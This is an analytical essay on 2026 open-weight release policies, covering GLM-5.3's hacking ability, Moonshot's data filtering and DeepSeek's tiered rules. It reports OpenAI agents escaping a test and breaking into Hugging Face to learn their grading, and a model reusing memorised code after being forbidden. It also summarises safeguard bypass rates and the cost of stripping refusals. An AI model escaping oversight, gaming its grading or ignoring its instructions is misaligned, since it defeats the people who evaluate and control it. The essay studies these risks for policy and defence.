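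The word "most" causes a separate problem. In the first section's invented example, when no comparable open model existed, a hosted service had a net benefit of 5 points and publishing the weights had a net benefit of 2. If "supports" means that the benefits exceed the harms, the evidence supports both options, and a developer following the rule would choose the worse one, publication. To get the best outcome, a developer would have to check whether each further step toward openness adds more benefit than harm, and stop before the first one that doesn't.

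The company had a chance to use the stages with its next large model, Inkling 2 Small, which it launched on Tinker with closed weights on 5 November. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines, 2026) said the company intended to publish the weights "next week after the completion of external safety testing and red-teaming", and cited the July post as its approach. Keeping the weights closed during testing is a real precaution, because the company could still change its mind. But it announced the timetable before it had the results, and did not say which results would change the timetable. A week is also too short to learn much about whether defences are ready.

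By then, the company could still argue that its models were behind the frontier, but the gap was much smaller than in July. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the model 31 points on its index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small, and predicted that it would become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. Chinese open models still led on several tests. In the company's own comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 77.0% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a programming test, and Inkling 2 Small solved 72.1%.

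Two weeks later, Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling 2 Mini, which runs on a laptop. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model solves 48.2% of DeepSWE, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters. It is far less capable than Inkling 2 Small, so it would easily pass a test that only compared it with frontier models. But it lets people do more on an ordinary computer with no provider watching, and a comparison with larger models can't show how much risk that adds.

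## Z.ai's GLM-5.3: a two-week delay and what followed

Two weeks after Thinking Machines proposed giving dangerous models to defenders first, the Chinese company Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026, warned that it was unusually good at hacking, and held back the weights for about two weeks while selected partners tested it. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build some attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to offer to the public in April, even as a hosted service. Anyone could now download a model with similar hacking ability, so people could begin to check the predictions about what would happen after such a release.

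### Mythos Preview: defenders first

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". It could find complicated flaws in software, but an attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to steal data or take control, and a serious attack may need several. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

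According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic feared attacks on the software that runs banks, hospitals, transport and energy supplies. It therefore gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some of these may have taken a long time to fix.

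Anthropic made a similar arrangement for its next model of this kind. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic can therefore end anyone's access, but it also decides which defenders get the strongest tool.

### Hugging Face turns to an open model

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Zuckerberg later cited, showed the danger of leaving defenders out. Hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during a test and broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the attack as the most prominent of several recent cases in which agents escaped their developers' control.

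Hugging Face wanted AI to help it investigate an attack, but safeguards on the leading US models blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. An investigator has to ask about the same code and methods the attacker used, so a safeguard that checks only the request can easily block an investigator as if they were an attacker. With an open model, Hugging Face did not have to persuade a provider of its good intentions during an emergency.

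A hosted service could have met this need if its provider had vetted Hugging Face beforehand. But no provider can foresee every organisation that will be attacked, and small organisations may never apply for vetting. The incident is therefore good evidence for giving defenders a capable model they control. It is weaker evidence for publishing GLM-5.3, because Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 had already alarmed some security researchers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found it about as good as leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, at roughly half the running cost.

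### Z.ai holds back the weights

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. All its improvement came from further training. Z.ai had deliberately let it practise finding flaws in controlled environments, but the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Z.ai reported these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
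|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find and confirm flaws in source code | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a complete exploit | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attack-building tasks finished in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai lists the Anthropic scores under Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5. Either way, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting flaws, the ability that had most worried Anthropic. It was also far ahead of the open models, so Z.ai could not use the defense that OpenAI and Thinking Machines had given for their releases, that they added little to what people could already download.

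The jump from GLM-5.2 also matters for judging older releases, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2 and Z.ai more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score without building a new base model. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have had to account for that gain. A state might be able to repeat the work, but few other attackers could, since Z.ai is a specialist developer that was worth $7 billion when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

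Z.ai said it would use the delay to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, and Z.ai planned to widen the group later. It had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. A "trusted access" programme would limit the model's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Of these measures, only the training would go with the published weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them.

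Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took it as a sign that risk management for open models in China was becoming more sophisticated. Wagner is not a detached observer, since Concordia published its risk framework with Z.ai three months later, but the delay was still a real change in practice.

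Z.ai also argued for eventual release, saying that open-source maintainers and small security teams needed advanced tools and that a few providers of closed models should not control those tools. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. "It must also have an open shield." It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said its models had already found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 serious ones and some in the Linux kernel.

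Z.ai could have done the scanning without publishing the weights. The main benefit of publication for defenders is privacy, because a company can check its unpatched software without showing it to a foreign provider.

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch and warned that open models with hacking ability close to that of the leading models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and keeping the weights closed had not prevented its own agents from breaking into Hugging Face shortly before. But unlike Z.ai, OpenAI could still withdraw its models.

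*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which describes Brockman's warning, suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat. It cites a joint test by the US and UK AI safety institutes in July, in which Kimi K3 did not gain full control on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, with safeguards off, averaged 20. The test was fair evidence about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking by Z.ai's own measurements.

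The same article reports that Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while still withholding those of the larger model. If Flash had much of the same hacking ability, releasing it undercut the purpose of the delay.

Z.ai published the full model's weights around the end of August under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions, most of which would need less memory than the original.

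### What testers found after publication

On 17 September CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, in words that Fasano and colleagues quote.

Anthropic's own assessment followed on 29 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran two sets of tests and also had its researchers work with the model. Anthropic used isolated environments, with targets set up only for the tests.

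ExploitBench tests whether a model can build a complete exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit across five levels, the highest of which is running any command on the target. In an earlier round that The Decoder reported, Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of 41 flaws with occasional human hints, and GPT-5.5 did so on two. No other model tested got that far. In Anthropic's September test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). With this many attempts, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

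The second set had 100 tasks based on real open-source programs, and each required the model to take full control of how a program ran. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older model Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. The percentages are too small to rank the two leading models reliably, but the gap between GLM-5.3 and its predecessor is consistent with the gap in Z.ai's own results.

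These figures don't contradict Z.ai's table, where GLM-5.3 is far behind Anthropic's newer model. Z.ai gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and compared GLM-5.3 with the April model.

One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is only one case, but it is closer to real misuse than a benchmark of known flaws.

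Fasano and colleagues also tested the model's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison is some evidence of how each product behaves when people first use it, but weaker evidence about determined attackers, who can remove an open model's safeguards altogether. Vonk puts the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, had given the same warning about GLM-5.2 in July, even though that model seemed potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models.

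Anthropic had a commercial interest in its findings. GLM-5.3 was a cheaper rival. It scored 60 points on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability at $0.68 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. A report that presents a competitor's model as dangerous and Anthropic's as well protected could help Anthropic win customers and build support for rules that favour closed models. But Z.ai's own scores and CAISI's assessment also support the finding that GLM-5.3 was exceptionally capable for an open model.

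In October, the security company Irregular reported further evidence from 13 simulated attacks it gave the published model, each with several stages that depended on one another (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. It may have treated the attacks as authorised security tests, which Z.ai's safeguards were meant to allow, but a criminal can also claim to be running an authorised test.

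Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. In other tests, the model kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular had forbidden this. Closed models also rely on memory, so the problem affects comparisons in general. Memorisation casts more doubt on tests that use familiar code than on the browser result, where the flaws were new.

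Fasano and colleagues' strongest claim was that weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 gave criminals and other attackers significantly more hacking power. The tests support this for attackers who had only open models, since no other model they could download was as good. The tests don't measure how many attackers would use GLM-5.3 or how often real targets would stop them.

### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert, who had welcomed gpt-oss a year earlier, thought people had greatly exaggerated the danger. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, published on 6 October, he argued that GLM-5.3 had tested their predictions. People had described Mythos as a weapon that could destabilise society in the wrong hands. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and that anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. Blanco (2026) reports in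 *GLM-5.3* that Lambert found nobody had yet publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and that he thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of risk. He wrote that those who warned of unprecedented damage had made a testable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

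Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), which quotes some of the warnings he had in mind. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thought Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" was more reasonable, though so far the chaos had been confined to companies running large digital products.

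Lambert's evidence counts against the most dramatic prediction, that a model like Mythos Preview would be enough for ordinary criminals to cripple a country's computers within weeks, because somebody would probably have noticed by October. But it is much weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 did little harm. When attackers run a model on their own machines, no provider has a record of their requests, and investigators may never learn which model they used. Suppose GLM-5.3 contributed to five serious attacks in its first month, and investigators had a 10% chance of publicly tracing each one to the model by then. The chance that they would trace none is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

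The claim about April has another problem. By the end of August, Glasswing's participants had been able to use Mythos Preview on important software for nearly five months, so attackers with GLM-5.3 faced better-prepared targets than attackers with a leaked Mythos would have in the spring. A quiet September could mean that the danger was never great or that the head start worked. Lambert's comparison can't show which without evidence of how many serious flaws defenders had repaired in the meantime.

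By the time Lambert wrote his second article, people were using the name "Black October" for a wave of critical flaws in popular software, including PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had suffered a major security incident. Lambert noted that cryptocurrency firms have always been frequent targets. A surge in disclosed flaws also doesn't mean an equal surge in attacks, because people often disclose a flaw so that others can fix it. The list of flaws doesn't show which models found them or how much GLM-5.3 contributed.

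Lambert, who said he was not a security expert, largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what he called a forced update to how the industry works with software. He expected the update to be expensive and hard, but believed people would manage it. He cited work by the research group Epoch AI to show why a dangerous ability does not lead directly to harm. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page.

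### Who gains more from a hacking model

Lambert also described open models as "providing balance" between attack and defence. Saxe (2026) had argued this more fully in July, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Like Zuckerberg, Saxe cited defenders' greater computing power, but also argued that defenders outnumber attackers and can search their own software for flaws before releasing it. In Saxe's view, defenders also have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly because they are already losing, while skilled attackers can break into almost any organisation without AI. Saxe added that criminals had been able to use AI to deceive people for several years without transforming their operations.

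This is a good argument for giving defenders strong models, but much of it supports hosted access. Saxe argued that closed models with strong hacking abilities should be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse, because attackers would avoid a service that might watch and block them. That would favour defenders more than open weights do. But Saxe also wanted American developers to publish weights more aggressively, because it would be risky for them to abandon the market for leading open models.

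In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe also warned that a model at GLM-5.2's level, running privately, could help criminals with many parts of their work at once. A person could supervise a team of AI agents during a break-in instead of doing every step. If most attackers avoid monitored services, an open model may be more useful to them than a slightly better closed one.

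Prices support the same conclusion. AISI found that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but a criminal with many possible targets may prefer dozens of cheap attempts to a single better one. Defenders can also use the cheaper models to scan more code for the same money.

However, defenders get the full benefit of finding a flaw only after somebody writes a fix and the owners of affected computers install it. An attacker needs only one computer without the fix. A cloud company that can update all its machines in a day is therefore better placed than a hospital that depends on old equipment. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results can't show how much monitoring and a quick response would help either organization.

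### What two weeks could buy

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time" because defenders who can use the best closed models can find and repair flaws before an open model catches up. AISI had calculated its lag of four to seven months by comparing the release dates of the leading open models with those of closed models that performed about as well. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks and the upper one from the longer simulated attacks. In October Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

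AISI had warned that it could not tell from its estimate whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. On Anthropic's two tests, GLM-5.3 nearly repeated it within about 18 weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, and Z.ai's delay extended the gap to about 20 weeks. On the wider range of four to seven months, two extra weeks add 7% to 12% to the preparation time.

How much the delay helps depends on how fast people make repairs. Suppose defenders already know about a flaw, and each month the owners of half the remaining vulnerable computers install the repair. Two weeks would protect a little over a quarter of the initially vulnerable computers, and five months would protect 97%. Most of the protection in this example comes from the time before Z.ai's announcement, when defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers did not. The delay also provides almost no protection against a flaw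 that nobody finds until the last day.

The two weeks were more useful to defenders who had not been in Glasswing. Z.ai's partners among them may have had their first chance to use a model this good at finding flaws. But Z.ai also chose who took part, so a hospital or a volunteer maintainer outside both programmes got such a model at about the same time as attackers did, and still had to learn to use it.

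Z.ai could also have used the time to make the published model safer. The later tests give little sign that it succeeded, since GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks and its safeguards failed most of the time in Anthropic's tests. Z.ai may have improved safeguards that were even weaker before the delay, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular compared the model before and after.

Z.ai announced its timetable before it had finished its checks, as Thinking Machines later did with Inkling 2 Small. Neither Baptista and Chen nor Axios reported any result that would have led Z.ai to wait longer. Z.ai also had a commercial reason not to wait. GLM-5.3 was only level with Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index, so a competitor could have overtaken it within months.

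Still, the delay did the public very little harm. Defenders who needed an open model in those two weeks could use GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face had done in July. A two-month delay would also have done very little harm, and it would have given Z.ai's partners four times as long to find flaws and other people more time to install the fixes.

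## Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving dangerous material out of training

Z.ai tried to make GLM-5.3 safer to publish by giving some defenders a head start. Two months later, its Chinese rival Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The published model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test. A version trained with the material solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

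Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. A large part of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. As Moonshot added more training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

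The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the programs' usual protections switched on. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to gain enough control to run arbitrary code.

### How much the removal offset

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
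| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot was already promoting K3 in mid-July, about 14 weeks before it launched K3.1 Pro. At that pace, a sixth of the gain is a little over two weeks of progress, roughly as long as Z.ai's delay.

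This calculation is a bit unfair to Moonshot, because a model that already solves 90% of the tasks has little room to improve. Counted another way, the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can partly offset this by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Since real attempts aren't independent, the attacker would probably need more than five.

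The removal changed how K3.1 Pro compared with other open-weight models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's score for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is better than the released version's score but worse than the unfiltered version's.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's stated rule was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that the company defended the release by saying K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Despite the word "absolute", this is a relative threshold, and it rises whenever a competitor launches a stronger closed model. It also treats a closed model that a provider monitors as equivalent to weights that anyone can run in private.

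In a later independent test, reported in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June, so this supports Moonshot's claim to be some months behind. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. In July's joint British and American test, by contrast, the earlier K3 had scored less than half the average of the leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

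AISI concluded that the lag between closed and open models had stayed roughly the same since July. The lag might have shrunk without Moonshot's filtering, but there is no sign that the filtering lengthened it.

K3.1 Pro remained a very good general model. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index of general ability, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5's 58. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Moonshot reported 65.7%, just below Opus 5.5. These scores rule out a crippling loss, but they can't show how much removing the dangerous material lowered the model's general ability, because they all come from the filtered version. To show that, Moonshot would have to publish the unfiltered version's general scores too, as it did with its hacking scores.

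One participant in a LessWrong discussion thought Moonshot could plausibly be accused of "safetywashing", since the headlines mentioned the filtering but not its weak effect. The charge seems harsh, because Moonshot published the numbers showing this itself. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same comparison, which would be a good idea.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

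Most safeguards leave a model's dangerous knowledge in place and teach the model not to use it. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that co-led the best-known experiments on filtering training data, argues that this is a plausible safeguard only when people use the model through a service the developer monitors. But if the model never learned the material, an attacker who has the weights must find the material and teach it to the model.

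Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives attempts to modify the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could provide one. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some models saw all the data, while others saw data from which the researchers had removed biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filter had two stages:

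1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". An AI model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on biology with possible dangerous uses. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and tried to separate the dangerous material from ordinary biology.

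The classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model. For their strictest filter, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and discarded every document the blocklist caught, more than 8% of the total.

They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what an attacker would need. The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly. The filtered models did little better than guessing, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

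Next they attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is too strong, because the models did acquire some of the missing knowledge. The attack also used only 300 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. A single high-end graphics processor could fine-tune a 6.9-billion-parameter model on that much text in about a day, though collecting enough relevant text would be harder. Filtering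 therefore stops people who can only download a model and follow instructions for removing its refusals from obtaining the dangerous knowledge, but a well-organised group could probably go further than the researchers did.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking helped. This second safeguard trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal activity, while its response to ordinary text stays the same. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information in the prompt.

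In 2025 they played this problem down because anyone with a search tool could read the same documents without a model. O'Brien (2026) has since changed position in a LessWrong post. O'Brien already knows how to program and still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone who can find a hundred papers on a virus may still benefit greatly from a model that reads them all, notices where they disagree and plans the next experiment. As models get better at reasoning, it matters less whether they learned a fact in training or just read it.

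O'Brien now worries that the 2025 paper was "too rosy" and that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. A robust safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning the dangerous material later and from reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. Nobody has shown how to do this, and O'Brien thinks it will take new science rather than more of the existing methods.

There has been progress on the first half. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data. They also periodically showed the model some of the unwanted text during training and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting that text. They used medical research papers as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to an unfiltered model's level, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as when the data had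 only been filtered.

Stronger suppression made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models got larger. That is encouraging, since many safeguards look best on small models. Still, 1 billion parameters is tiny next to K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion. Making knowledge harder to learn also doesn't stop a model from using it when somebody pastes it into the prompt.

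Companies have had mixed results. A commenter in O'Brien's thread pointed out that Anthropic used a different method and got results similar to those in *Deep Ignorance*, and that OpenAI's negative results are hard to reconcile with both. OpenAI's results may differ partly because it filtered less thoroughly. It only thinned out several of gpt-oss's biology datasets, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove everything relevant.

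### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Thinking Machines uses the biology results to argue that some dangerous abilities don't come automatically with general intelligence. A model can't work out by reasoning alone which reagent worked in a particular experiment or at what temperature. It has to read the result somewhere, so a developer may be able to leave documents containing such results out of training without harming ordinary use. This supports Greenblatt's call to keep dangerous virology out of open-weight models. The company also criticises researchers who treat hacking tests as another benchmark to optimise and celebrate the gains.

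It calls this a hypothesis and has published no experiments of its own on the question. It also names the main objection, that a capable model might reconstruct what the developer removed. A LessWrong reader raised the same objection with O'Brien in 2025, arguing that a model that knows enough physics and chemistry might work out how to build a bomb if someone asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy quickly. The reader thought models at the time were bad at such leaps but later ones might not be.

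Hacking depends much more on general skill. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how the program goes wrong, which is also most of what an attacker needs to know. The attacker can often get the rest from the target itself. In Moonshot's test, the model received the source code and a hint in its prompt, and even for biology, filtering failed when the prompt supplied the relevant information.

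Moonshot's results fit this account. K3.1 Pro scored almost 48 points higher than K3, although Moonshot had tried to remove the security material from the additional training. Some of it may have remained, since ordinary code is full of security fixes and discussions of bugs. But most of the gain probably came from the model getting better at programming and at long tasks in general.

The result is weaker evidence that hacking can't be separated at all, because Moonshot started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Removing material from later training can't remove what a model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data before their models had learned anything. To find out how much hacking ability depends on security material, someone would have to train a strong programming model from scratch without it. O'Brien once expected that to be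 difficult, but had expected the same of biology.

A developer could also stop adding to the problem by leaving out hacking practice of the kind Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. That takes less work than filtering trillions of words, and Moonshot has now shown that a model can do very well at general programming without such practice.

### What defenders and researchers lose

Filtering takes the same ability away from everyone who uses the published model, including people with legitimate uses for it. Security teams often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and biologists who work on vaccines need to know how viruses spread. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to unrelated abilities, but that finding does not cover virology, which is closely related to the filtered material.

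Moonshot acknowledged that leaving dangerous material out of training has a downside for defenders. It argued that open models help organisations check old software that hardly anyone reviews, and that hacking ability should spread gradually. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during an attack shows how much open models can matter to defenders.

Critics of filtering can also argue that it hurts defenders more than attackers. Saxe pointed out that attackers can fine-tune an open model to be better at hacking than it was at release. A criminal group with a few skilled members might do that, while a hospital's small IT department would use the model as it came. On this view, filtering deprives the hospital of help with its defense while only delaying the criminals.

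The argument is strong against a filter that skilled people can reverse cheaply, but it doesn't account for the many attackers who wouldn't know how to retrain a model with trillions of parameters or couldn't afford to. Defenders can also share the work. For example, a security company could retrain the filtered model and offer it to hospitals as a service without publishing it. But if anyone publishes a restored version, the filter no longer protects against unskilled attackers either.

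A filtered model can still use biology papers supplied in its prompt, and this weakness helps legitimate researchers as well as attackers. A vaccine team can supply the papers it needs and get useful work from the model. The team loses the convenience of a model that already knows the field, and perhaps some connections that only such a model would notice. An attacker loses the same things and may also be less able to tell which papers matter.

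A developer can further reduce what legitimate users lose by keeping the unfiltered version on its own servers for people it has vetted. Moonshot had already trained an unfiltered version. As with any vetted access, volunteers and small teams might miss out. Safety researchers especially need both versions, since they can learn what filtering does only by comparing them. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models for this reason, which was easy to justify because the models were small and far less capable than frontier models.

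For hacking, a more selective filter might spare defenders most of the loss. A commenter in O'Brien's thread argued that current models are much better at spotting insecure code than at building a complete exploit, and GLM-5.3's scores showed the same gap. If a developer could remove practice in building exploits from training while preserving the model's ability to find and repair flaws, defenders would keep what they use most. Moonshot counted a task as solved only when the attack worked, so its test can't show whether its filter did this. Testing both versions on finding and fixing the same flaws would show how much of the 9.5-point loss fell on defenders.

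## DeepSeek's three levels for publishing weights

Moonshot's rule for K3.1 Pro covered only hacking. Six weeks later, on 3 December 2026, its competitor DeepSeek published broader rules for its own future models. DeepSeek said it would keep publishing weights but would first check its most capable models more strictly. It will place each model at one of three levels by comparing it with other companies' models. At the highest level, it will keep the weights closed unless it can document that the remaining risk is safely below a limit it calls a red line.

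The rules appear in a 12-page summary of an internal policy. DeepSeek announced its conditions in advance, so outsiders can compare its next releases with them. Thinking Machines explained its rule only after it published Inkling.

### What DeepSeek tests

The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks, such as help with designing a weapon;
- harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion or deception to change what people believe or do on a large scale;
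- loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

赵 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that DeepSeek counts many behaviours as the last of these, including a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals and seeking power.

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the planned form of release lower the risk enough. To illustrate the difference between ability and tendency, 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, distinguishes a model that could deceive people but does not tend to from one that does deceive them.

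Tendency matters for loss of control, because most people who download a model will use it unmodified. A low tendency is much less reassuring about misuse, because anyone with the weights can train out a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its weights separately, so a model approved as a service still needs its own approval as a download. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will switch off its server-side filters and test the model again in all four areas.

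This is an important check, but removing the filters is only part of a worst-case test like OpenAI's. If DeepSeek only removes the filters, it will learn what an ordinary user gets from the download but may underestimate what a skilled attacker could get.

### The levels

DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models available only through a controlled service, such as an API.

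| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment, including tests without provider-run safeguards |
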